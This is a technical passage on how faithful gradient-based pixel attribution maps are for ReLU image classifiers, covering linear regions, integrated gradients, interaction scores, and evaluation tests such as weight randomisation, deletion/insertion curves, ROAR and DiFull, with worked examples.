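The one-filter network of Adebayo and colleagues is the case in which every $v_{ij}$ equals 1. Number the filter's weights $w_{kl}$ with $k$ and $l$ running from −1 to 1, so that the unit at row $i$ and column $j$ receives

$$z_{ij} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} w_{kl}\, x_{i+k,\,j+l}.$$

A pixel $x_{ij}$ away from the border enters $z_{i-k,\,j-l}$ with the weight $w_{kl}$, so its derivative is

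$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i-k,\,j-l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. (Adebayo and colleagues print plus signs in the indices of $a$, which is correct if the network flips the filter before applying it.) The nine units that cover such a pixel have $2^9$ on-off patterns, so its derivative can take at most 512 different values, however finely the image grades its brightness.

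Well inside an evenly lit area, the units are all on or all off, so the derivative is the sum of the weights or zero. At the edge of an object, some units can switch. For example, on a row of pixels, a unit with the filter (−1, 2) is on where the brightness is even, but off where it falls by more than half from one pixel to the next.

Even in this network, the gradient map does not always behave like an edge detector. If all the weights are positive, no patch of a normal image can switch a unit off, so the map is flat whatever the image contains. Once an edge is sharp enough to switch a unit, sharpening it further does not change the map, whereas an ordinary edge detector would respond more strongly.

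Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps a similar principle applies for stacked convolutional layers". Nie and colleagues prove that in a network with one convolutional layer, many random filters and random output weights, the gradient map is close to random noise, which seems to suggest the opposite. The results differ because of the output weights. Summing gives every position the same weight, so flat areas of the image stay flat in the map, while random output weights give neighbouring pixels unrelated derivatives even in flat areas.

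Edges can appear in the gradient maps of trained networks for another reason. Nie and colleagues point out that the first-layer filters of these networks mostly detect edges, so patches without edges tend to leave the filters' ReLUs off, and a ReLU that is off passes no derivative to its pixels. A map that traces outlines may therefore reflect how filters and ReLUs work rather than how the network recognises a class, which is why Adebayo and colleagues also test maps on networks with random weights.

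### Linear regions

The gradient in the row example was exact until a unit switched, and the same is true of every ReLU network. The activation pattern is the list of which units are on or off, and a linear region is the set of images that share one pattern. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes how these regions divide the space of possible images, with the network computing a linear function plus a constant on each. If the network uses max-pooling, the pattern must also record which value is largest in each block.

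Two forward passes are enough to check whether a particular change to an image stays inside the region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that each region is a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces and no dents. So if the original and changed images have the same pattern, every image on the straight line between them has it too.

The faces are flat because, inside a region, the input $z_j$ of every unit is itself a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The images at which $z_j = 0$ according to this function form a flat surface, and the image's distance from that surface is $|z_j|$ divided by the length of the gradient of $z_j$. The nearest border is therefore at a distance of

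$$d(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z_j(x) \rVert}.$$

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the same formula for other ways of measuring distance. In the row example, the units' inputs, with the 0.5 already subtracted, are −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Each gradient contains one −1 and one 1, so its length is $\sqrt{2}$ and all three borders are $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ away. The last pixel can rise by 0.5 on its own before it switches a unit, which is more than 0.35 because the shortest way to the border changes two pixels.

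Beyond the border the error comes from the changes in slope. Suppose the image changes along a straight line from $x$ to $x + h$, and let $t$ go from 0 to 1 along the way. The score along this line is a chain of straight pieces. Let $m_0$ be its initial slope and $m_k$ its slope after the $k$-th border, which the line crosses at $t_k$. The gradient map predicts a change of $m_0$, and its error is

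$$f(x+h) - f(x) - m_0 = \sum_k (m_k - m_{k-1})(1 - t_k).$$

Each change of slope adds to the error in proportion to how much of the line is left. In the row example, the last pixel rises by 2 and crosses a border a quarter of the way along. The slope goes from 0 to 2, so the error is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, as before. Positive and negative slope changes can cancel, so crossing many borders does not necessarily produce a large error.

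### How small the regions are in trained networks

More units mean more possible borders near an image. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured the distance from an input to the nearest border in small fully connected networks trained on the MNIST digits. The average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n before, during and after training, where n is the number of units. For a network with 192 units, that is between about 0.002 and 0.008.

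They also counted regions along lines through the all-zero input and a training image. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline follow part of such a line. A line crossed roughly as many regions as the network had units. This is far below the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with the number of units, but the gradient can still change many times between baseline and image.

Lee and colleagues studied a fully connected MNIST network that classified 98% of test images correctly. No two of the 10,000 test images were in the same region. The median distance to the nearest border was 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091. When they measured distance as the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the median was 0.0053. A typical image therefore has at least one pixel that, if changed alone by slightly more than 0.0053, moves the image out of its region. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as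 is common, that change is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Croce and colleagues made a less direct but more telling measurement for convolutional networks. Within the linear region around an image, the network is a linear classifier, so simple geometry gives the distance to the nearest change of class. If this distance is no greater than the distance to the region's border, it is the exact size of the smallest change that alters the network's decision. In normally trained networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, tested on digits, traffic signs and pictures of clothing, this condition held for none of the test images. In fully connected networks, it held for between 0.02% and 1.12% of them.

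The nearest border was always closer than the nearest change of class that the linear function predicted. These networks' gradient maps can still be good approximations that far away, but being exact for small changes does not guarantee it.

This distance is harder to calculate for photographs because it requires the gradient of every unit. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer convolutional network on colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels and found that the calculation would need a cluster of graphics processors. Instead, they compared the gradient map at each photograph with the maps at nearby images, in which no pixel value differed by more than 8/256 of the full range. For the median photograph, the absolute differences between the maps added up to 777 on average, and to 1,118 for the most different map they found. These totals are sums over about 268,000 input values and are hard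 to judge without knowing the size of the gradient, but they show that the map changes even when the pixel values change this little.

Direct measurements for networks of ImageNet size are hard to find, but the borders are probably extremely close. A layer that applies 64 filters at every position of a 224 by 224 image has 3.2 million units, and dividing 1.5 by that number gives less than a millionth. This is only a rough guide, because Hanin and Rolnick ran their experiments on much smaller, fully connected networks.

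Even when regions are small, the gradient may still be roughly right a little further away. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested this on the convolutional networks VGG8 and ResNet18, using small colour photographs from the CIFAR collections. They shifted each of 1,024 training images around a small circle, counted the regions along the way, and measured how far the scores deviated from straight-line interpolation between neighbouring points on the circle.

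The two measurements were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations ranging from −0.15 to 0.27 across all the networks. On essentially every path, a ResNet18 trained without shifted and mirrored copies of its images deviated more from a straight line than one trained with them, but it crossed more regions on only 3% of the paths. Making the network wider steadily increased the number of regions, but the deviation fell beyond a certain width. Neighbouring regions in large networks can have almost the same slope, so crossing a border may change the gradient very little.

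This weakens any argument that gradient maps must be useless because linear regions are tiny, but it does not show that the maps are accurate over larger distances. Gamba and colleagues compared the scores with a line drawn between two images, whereas a gradient map extends the slope at one image, which can differ from the slopes at nearby images.

### Pixels needed together and pixels that can replace each other

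Slope changes can have very different meanings. Consider two networks with two pixels each, both at the image (1, 1) and with a black baseline of (0, 0). The first is the example from the test for additivity,

$$\mathrm{AND}(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

which is 1 if both pixels are white and 0 if either is black. The second computes

$$\mathrm{OR}(a, b) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b),$$

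which is 1 if at least one pixel is white. At (1, 1) the ReLU in the first network is on and passes the derivatives (1, 1). In the second it is off, and the gradient is (0, 0).

Integrated gradients averages the derivative with respect to each pixel as both pixels brighten together from black. In the AND network, the ReLU is off for the first half of the path and on for the second, so each derivative is 0 and then 1, which averages ½. In the OR network, the score rises during the first half and then stays at 1, so each derivative is 1 and then 0, which also averages ½.

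| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Score at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Fall in score if one pixel goes black | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in score if both go black | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients sum exactly to the change in score for both networks, but they give the same map whether the pixels are needed together or can replace each other. Both scores rise from 0 to 1, and both networks treat the two pixels alike, so any method that also treats them alike and sums exactly to the change in score, such as Shapley values, must give each pixel ½.

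The gradient distinguishes the two networks but does not reveal the interaction, because (1, 1) is also the gradient of the additive score $a + b$, and (0, 0) is also the gradient of a constant score. Gradient times input adds up to the wrong total for both networks, 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

The OR network shows saturation, where the score has stopped rising although the pixels that raised it are still there. It applies the one-pixel network of Sundararajan and colleagues, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, to the sum $a + b$. In their example, the score is flat because one pixel is brighter than it needs to be. In an image, the score can also be flat because many pixels provide the same evidence, so any one of them could be removed without lowering it.

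*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle. One can still recognise it if any single pixel is missing, but this becomes much harder if all the pixels of a wheel are missing. Each of the wheel's pixels is unimportant on its own, so the importance of the wheel does not follow from the importance of its pixels.

A slightly larger OR network puts numbers on this. Suppose a wheel has 100 pixels, each 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is not, and that 60 are enough to recognise it:

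$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(1 - \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_{100}}{60}\right).$$

With the whole wheel visible, the score is 1 and every derivative is 0. Removing any 40 of the wheel's 100 pixels doesn't change the score, but removing all 100 lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients give each pixel 0.01, which correctly adds up to 1 for the whole wheel. For a group of 40 pixels, these values add up to 0.4, although removing the group has no effect. For a group of 70, they add up to 0.7, although removing the group lowers the score by only 0.5.

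### Reporting interactions separately

A second list could accompany the pixel map and give the interactions between pixels. This works well for AND and OR. The comparison of four scores, which gave 1 for AND, gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. A positive number means that the pixels do more together than separately, and a negative number means that they partly replace each other.

Some interaction scores use the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the class score, which includes the mixed derivative for every pair of pixels. In a ReLU network, these second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so these scores require replacing the ReLU with a smooth function first. A common choice is softplus, $\log(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$, which gets closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ grows.

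The signs are then correct, but the sizes depend heavily on $\beta$. At (1, 1), the mixed derivative of the AND network is about 0.2 with $\beta = 1$ and about 0.0005 with $\beta = 10$. The OR network has the same values with a minus sign. The more closely the smooth network matches the original, the closer the Hessian is to zero, unless the image is near a border. Averaging the Hessian over a path from a baseline to the image makes it more likely that borders are included, but the result then depends on the baseline.

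Shapley interaction scores avoid derivatives. They extend the idea of averaging over orders from single pixels to pairs:

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the comparison of four scores. Apart from the pair, only the pixels in $S$ are restored from the baseline. For two pixels, $S$ can only be empty, and the result is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. For $d$ pixels, the exact sum has $2^{d-2}$ terms per pair, so for images one has to estimate it from a sample.

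Scoring every pair already takes a lot of memory and compute. The 150,528 input values of a 224 by 224 colour image form about 11.3 billion pairs. At four bytes each, their scores take up 45 gigabytes for one image and one class. Computing the full Hessian takes about 150,000 passes, one per row, each needing roughly as much compute as a gradient calculation. Removing every pair of values once, with the remaining values held at a single setting, takes over 11 billion forward passes, or 13 days at 10,000 images per second.

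Even a complete list of pairs can fail to show how the score depends on the pixels. In the wheel example, removing one or two pixels leaves the score at 1, so when the rest of the wheel is visible, the four scores give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for every pair. The Shapley interaction score is nonzero because it is also calculated from wheels with most of their pixels missing. But it is −1/5,940 for each of the 4,950 pairs, and a reader would hardly conclude from this value that any 60 of the 100 pixels are enough. Listing triples as well would require about 570 trillion scores for the colour image.

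Interactions are much more practical to test between groups of pixels than between single pixels. Dividing the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 patches and only 19,110 pairs, which a computer can test by removing them. But the scores then leave out interactions within a patch, and someone has to choose the patches beforehand, even though an object part such as a wheel rarely fits into a square. Srinivas and Fleuret instead use the groups that the network already forms. A unit in a convolutional layer responds to a whole patch, so they assign scores to the network's internal units as well as to the pixels.

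## How the faithfulness of a pixel map is tested

For a network with two or three pixels, anyone can check a map by computing the scores by hand. Some checks remain easy for real networks. Testing exactness in sum takes only an addition and a comparison, and a gradient map needs no test of exactness for small changes.

To check fully whether a map is exact for removal, researchers would have to run a forward pass for every group of pixels, so they have devised indirect tests. Some sample a few groups of pixels, and others check for a property that a faithful map should have, such as changing when the network changes.

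### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of trained networks with maps of the same networks after overwriting their weights. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the weights do, whereas an edge detector would produce the same picture both times because it uses only the image.

Their largest network was Inception v3, a convolutional classifier whose top five guesses include the correct ImageNet class 93.9% of the time. They first replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the map. Then they worked down block by block until, after 17 steps, no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were. They repeated the tests on small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They mainly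 measured the similarity between maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Gradient maps changed substantially. So did the maps of Grad-CAM, a method that computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. The maps of guided backpropagation showed almost no change, even when all the weights were random. This method computes the gradient, but at every ReLU on the way back it also replaces negative derivatives with zero. A network with two pixels shows what this does:

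$$f(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b).$$

At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), because it discards the −1 that arrives at the second ReLU. If the second output weight changes from −1 to −100, the gradient becomes (1, −100), but the guided map stays at (1, 0).

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the rank correlation used absolute or signed values. In the Inception v3 maps of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks had random weights, and the correlation of the absolute values stayed above zero. The correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying a fixed image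 by random numbers. The effect is strongest for images that are mostly black, such as MNIST digits.

A map that looks the same after the model's weights are randomised can still be correct. For a linear model with random weights, gradient times input looks like a noisy copy of the image, but its value at each pixel is exactly how much the output falls when that pixel is set to zero.

Their other test randomises the data. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Their gradient maps again differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as an explanation.

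### Do the randomisation tests depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar maps from trained and random networks may be due to the task rather than the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's map and a correct map of the trained network might both highlight it.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image determines the class. For one task, they combined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The first photograph came from one group of five classes and the second from another, and only the first determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to an accuracy of about 77%. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random network. Its maps also differed between trained and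 random networks on MNIST digits with added shapes, and on a task of detecting whether half of the digit was missing. Plain gradients passed these tests too. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients and may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

Yona and Greenfeld support their objection with example maps rather than measured similarities. The examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the model, but not that it is exact. Only the gradient is exact for small changes to the input, and it changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. A map that stayed the same therefore cannot have been exact for both networks, whatever the task. The objection is stronger against the conclusion that guided backpropagation highlights the wrong object.

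Comparing maps can also understate how much a method depends on the weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between two such distributions. As randomisation moved down the layers, this distance distinguished the trained network from the randomised ones even where their maps looked alike.

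A map can pass the tests without being faithful. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and output noise. Its maps would change completely with every re-initialisation, but they would contain no information about how the score depends on the pixels. The gradient with all its signs reversed would also pass as well as the gradient itself.

### Deletion and insertion curves

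In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, that rank pixels by their values in the map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes both. Deletion replaces pixels with a baseline such as black, starting with the highest-ranked, and reruns the classifier after each step until none of the original image is left. A small area under the curve of the class's probability against the number of pixels removed is good, because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from the baseline, often a blurred copy of the image, and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

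These tests come closest to measuring exactness for removal. If a map is exact for removal, the $k$ pixels with the largest numbers are the $k$ whose removal lowers the score most. Its ranking is therefore the best possible for both curves, provided that they track the class score and use the map's own baseline. But a map with the best possible ranking need not be exact, because the curves depend only on the ranking. Cubing every number in the map, for example, leaves both areas unchanged. The curves also cover very few groups of pixels. Removing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time tests only 50,176 of the $2^{50{,}176}$ possible groups.

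When pixels interact, the best ranking for insertion can differ from the best one for deletion. Take

$$f(a, b, c) = \max\bigl(0.6a,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(b + c - 1)\bigr)$$

at (1, 1, 1) with a black baseline. The score is 1. Pixel $a$ alone gives 0.6, and $b$ and $c$ together give 1, but neither does anything without the other. The table gives the average score over the three steps of each test. Since $b$ and $c$ are interchangeable, it covers all the possible rankings.

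| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| b, a, c | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| b, c, a | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The gradient at this image is (0, 1, 1), which corresponds to the last ranking. It is exact for small changes but has the lowest combined result. Integrated gradients give about (0.43, 0.29, 0.29) and have the highest combined result. Small changes to $a$ have no effect while $b$ and $c$ are both white, but $a$ is the most useful pixel to restore first.

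A more common criticism is that a photograph with thousands of black pixels looks unlike anything the classifier saw in training. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that removal-based measures do not check for this and suggests that they can be severely misleading. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls it a fundamental limitation. How much this matters depends on the question. Exactness for removal is defined in terms of the scores of these same masked images, so the curves are relevant evidence for it. But if the probability falls because the black pixels form a strange texture, the curve does not show which pixels the classifier relies on in ordinary photographs.

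A high value may also mean little without a control. *AgroVisNet* (2026) applied the insertion test to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 200 test images. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ reached areas under the curve of 0.932 and 0.925, but a random ranking reached 0.902.

Some related measures multiply the image by the map and record how far the classifier's confidence drops. A map with the value 1 at every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. The 2025 survey reports that a "bizarrely incorrect" map called Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods on existing measures.

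### Training a method on the test

If a good map is one with good curves, one can train a network to produce such maps directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with a method called Ra-NEM, which leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network that ranks the pixels. For each training image, the method draws a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, and replaces the rest with black, noise or a blurred copy. It then adjusts the second network to raise the probability that the classifier gives the original class. Because $k$ is random, the training covers the whole insertion curve.

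They compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used for training. The classifiers were three convolutional networks (ResNet50, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other. They measured faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve, with missing pixels blurred, minus the area under the deletion curve, with removed pixels set to black. For 100 of the photographs, the table also shows how much the map changes when the image contains slight noise, and the rank correlation between the map and that of a network with random weights.

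| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Change under noise (lower is steadier) | Correlation after randomisation (near 0 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.294 | 1.332 | 0.075 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 1.298 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | 0.599 | −0.082 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.362 | −0.017 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.152 | 0.051 |

RISE covers random parts of the image and gives higher scores to the pixels that remain visible when the class's probability is high. Grad-CAM++'s noise result is for the convolutional networks only. The four methods left out of the table scored between 0.343 and 0.455 on the first measure, so the plain gradient ranked last of the nine methods.

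The derivatives can still be correct despite this result, because they predict the effect of small changes, whereas the curves come from removing pixels completely and in large groups. The noise measurement can even count against an exact map. Slight noise often moves an image into another linear region, where the correct gradient is different, so an exact map has to change too.

Ra-NEM's advantage comes partly from training on the same criterion, yet it ranked only fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. The filling also affects the scores. On ConvNeXt, switching from black for both curves to blur lowered Ra-NEM's score from 0.466 to 0.261, RISE's from 0.267 to 0.198, and that of integrated gradients from 0.191 to 0.160, but the order of the three methods stayed the same.

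A single ranking can be the best at every $k$ only if the best group of $k$ pixels is always part of the best group of $k + 1$. The three-pixel example breaks this rule because the best single pixel is $a$ and the best pair is $b$ and $c$. Møller and colleagues concede that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but point out that anyone who presents importance as a single map makes the same assumption. They also state that only the order of Ra-NEM's numbers has meaning, not their size, so the map with the best curves in this comparison is not meant to be exact in any of the three senses.

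(Their printed formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, contrary to their description in words. With the same filling, insertion and deletion would then always favour the same ranking. Under the usual procedure they need not, as the three-pixel example shows.)

### Remove and retrain

Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar images by retraining the classifier. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes a map for every training and test image and replaces a fixed share of each image's highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative colour. It then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) describes the loss of accuracy after this retraining as the measure of faithfulness. Because the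 new network has seen altered images in training, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain the loss.

But the new network that ROAR trains is a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, that brightness determines the class, and the original network uses only the first pixel. An exact map gives all the credit to the first pixel. When ROAR removes that pixel from every image and retrains, the new network learns to use the second pixel and loses no accuracy, so the exact map gets the worst possible result. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly this redundant.

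The positions of the missing pixels can also reveal the class. If a map marks the outline of an object, as gradient maps often do, blacking out those pixels leaves a black outline that the new network can learn to recognise. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits a later test, ROAD, with showing that the shape of the mask leaks class information. ROAD fills in the missing pixels with estimated values and does not retrain the network.

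ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the data after the removal. This helps show which parts of the images a classifier could learn from, but it doesn't test any of the three kinds of exactness.

### Image cells that cannot affect the score

A more direct approach is to build a network for which part of the correct map is known. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid and compute the map for the class of one of them. Their measure is the share of the map's positive values that lies in that photograph's cell:

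$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} A^+(p)},$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the value at pixel $p$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform one gets 0.25. They used two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They computed 2,000 maps per method in each setting.

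In the grid pointing game, an earlier version of the test, the network processes the whole grid at once. Pixel-level gradients did poorly, with positive values nearly as common outside the correct cell as inside. It is unclear whether this makes the gradients wrong, because the other photographs can affect the score. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the second dog contributed to the first dog's score.

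Rao and colleagues therefore introduced DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and uses a separate output layer to classify each one. The other three photographs cannot influence the target's score. One of them shows the same class as the target, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling that class.

Plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all had near-perfect results. The gradient's result follows from the chain rule, since the derivative with respect to any disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM assigned credit to both copies of the repeated class because it averages derivatives over all positions. RISE also assigned credit to disconnected cells because pixels under the same random mask share credit.

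DiFull tests whether a map gives zero to pixels that have no influence. Any map that is exact for small changes or for removal must do so. A map that is exact in sum needs only the right total, so it could still give such pixels credit. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, DiFull cannot show whether the values inside the correct cell are right. For example, if disconnected pixels surrounded the inputs of the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, the guided map of (1, 0) would pass even though it leaves out $b$.

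They also found that blurring integrated gradients can improve their score in the grid pointing game. On VGG11, with images of 448 by 448 pixels, a blur 257 pixels wide raised the score above Grad-CAM's. Results on DiFull fell slightly because the blur spread credit across the borders between cells. Integrated gradients are exact for removal in an additive model, but blurring them would make them inexact.

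### Models with known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, use models that are sums of known terms, each depending on a few inputs:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where $D_j$ is the set of inputs in term $j$. The value of each term is its true contribution. They reject the gradient as a standard of truth because a derivative can be negative when the contribution is positive, as happens when a curve has passed its peak.

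A term with several inputs does not determine how its value should be divided among them, so the MatchEffects algorithm compares totals. It links each term to every entry of the explanation that shares an input with it, then compares the sum of the terms' contributions with the sum of the entries in each connected group. For example, the terms of $F = a + bc$ at $a = 2$, $b = 3$, $c = 1$ contribute 2 and 3. The explanations (2, 1.5, 1.5) and (2, 3, 0) both match perfectly, because the entries for $b$ and $c$ add up to 3 in each.

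A second number measures how closely the explanation's entries match the model's terms. Each link's score is the number of inputs that its entry and term share, divided by the number that appear in either. The score is 1 for $a$ and ½ for each link to the product, and the average over the two groups is 0.75. Without this second number, an explanation could get a perfect result by assigning the whole output to all the inputs together.

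MatchEffects thus tests exactness in sum separately for each group of inputs. Integrated gradients pass for every differentiable model of this kind if the true contributions are measured from the same baseline. This is because the integrated gradients of the model are the sum of those of its terms, and each term's integrated gradients add up to that term's change from the baseline. Gradient times input can fail even without interactions, as it did for $x_1^2 + 3x_2$.

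Carmichael and Scheirer compared five methods, none of them gradient maps: SHAP, a variant of SHAP for correlated inputs, partial dependence, MAPLE, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs. One of their models was a small convolutional network for a selection of MNIST digits, reduced to 12 by 10 pixels. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 if they are at right angles, so doubling every contribution would not count as an error. SHAP had an error of 0.049, its variant 0.175, LIME 0.253, MAPLE 0.318 and partial dependence 0.660. Across their experiments, methods whose contributions added up to nearly the right output did not necessarily get the individual contributions right.

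The test works for a convolutional network only if the network splits into separate terms, so no unit can depend on the whole image. In an ordinary classifier, all the pixels fall into a single group, and the test can compare only the total. Carmichael and Scheirer add that their framework can identify bad methods but cannot prove that a method is faithful for all models.

### Why the tests rank methods differently

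Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have identified different methods as the most faithful. The 2025 survey also found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank methods differently. The results for three methods that appear in several of the tests show how this happens.

| Method | Weights randomised | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Poor | Near-perfect |
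| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Poor | Near-perfect |
| Grad-CAM (last layer) | Map changes | Good | Credits a disconnected cell |

Guided backpropagation passes DiFull because it sends nothing along connections that do not exist, even if the weights are random. Grad-CAM depends on the learned weights, but it averages away the position information that DiFull requires. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage in the grid pointing game comes from explaining only the last layers of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at the same layer, the results were comparable to Grad-CAM's.

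A further reason applies to the removal tests. When pixels interact, no method can be exact for removal at every image, so each method gets some groups of pixels wrong, and the ranking of methods depends on which groups a test includes. Deletion begins by removing a few pixels from a complete image, while insertion begins by adding a few to an empty one. In the OR network, removing one of the two white pixels doesn't change the score, but adding one to a black image produces the whole score. A map that gives each pixel 0 is therefore right only about the removal, and a map that gives each pixel 1 is right only about the addition.

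## What one number per pixel cannot tell about an unrestricted network

Better tests would not settle every disagreement between pixel maps, because some of the properties people want from a map are incompatible when the network can take any form. Several mathematical results show which properties conflict. These results all rest on assumptions about the network, so it matters which kinds of network they leave out.

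### A linear function has one parameter too many

Within a linear region, a ReLU network computes $w^\top x + b$. For an image of $D$ values, this function has $D + 1$ parameters ($D$ slopes and one constant), but a map holds only $D$ numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret use this count to prove an impossibility result.

They ask for two properties. Under weak dependence, the map $S$ stays the same throughout a linear region and depends only on that region's $w$ and $b$. The gradient has this property. Completeness, which they define more loosely than exactness in sum, requires only some fixed rule $\phi$ that recovers the score from the map and the image,

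$$\phi(S(x), x) = f(x),$$

for every piecewise linear $f$. In a second version, the rule recovers the difference from a baseline's score and can use the baseline's map as well.

Suppose a method has both properties. Its map for a region then compresses $D + 1$ numbers into $D$, so two different functions, with parameters $(w, b)$ and $(w', b')$, must share a map. The rule computes the score from only the map and the image, so it gives both functions the same score, and $w^\top x + b = w'^\top x + b'$ for every image $x$ in the region. But two linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which is a contradiction.

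The compression step needs a condition that Srinivas and Fleuret don't state, such as that the map varies continuously with $w$ and $b$. For continuous maps, the step is a known theorem of topology. Without such a condition, a map could pack two real numbers into one without loss by interleaving their digits, and the proof fails for a map made this way. That map would be unreadable, however, and would change abruptly when the weights changed slightly.

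The score changes from image to image within a region, so a map that stays the same throughout the region cannot add up to the score for every image in it, and therefore cannot be exact in sum.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function of two variables that has jumps, which no ReLU network can compute. A continuous function shows the same thing:

$$f = x_1 + 2x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2 - 4).$$

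At (4, 4) and at (1.5, 1.5) the ReLU is on, and the function is $4x_1 + 3x_2 - 4$. The baseline is zero.

| | (4, 4) | (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 24 | 6.5 |
| Gradient | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (16, 12) | (6, 4.5) |
| Integrated gradients | (13, 11) | (3, 3.5) |
| Fall when each pixel alone is removed | (16, 12) | (3.5, 4.5) |

Integrated gradients rank the first pixel higher at (4, 4) and the second pixel higher at (1.5, 1.5), although the same linear function applies at both images. On the path from zero, the slopes are (1, 2) until the ReLU switches on, so the second pixel contributes more on that part. That part makes up a quarter of the path to (4, 4), but two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5).

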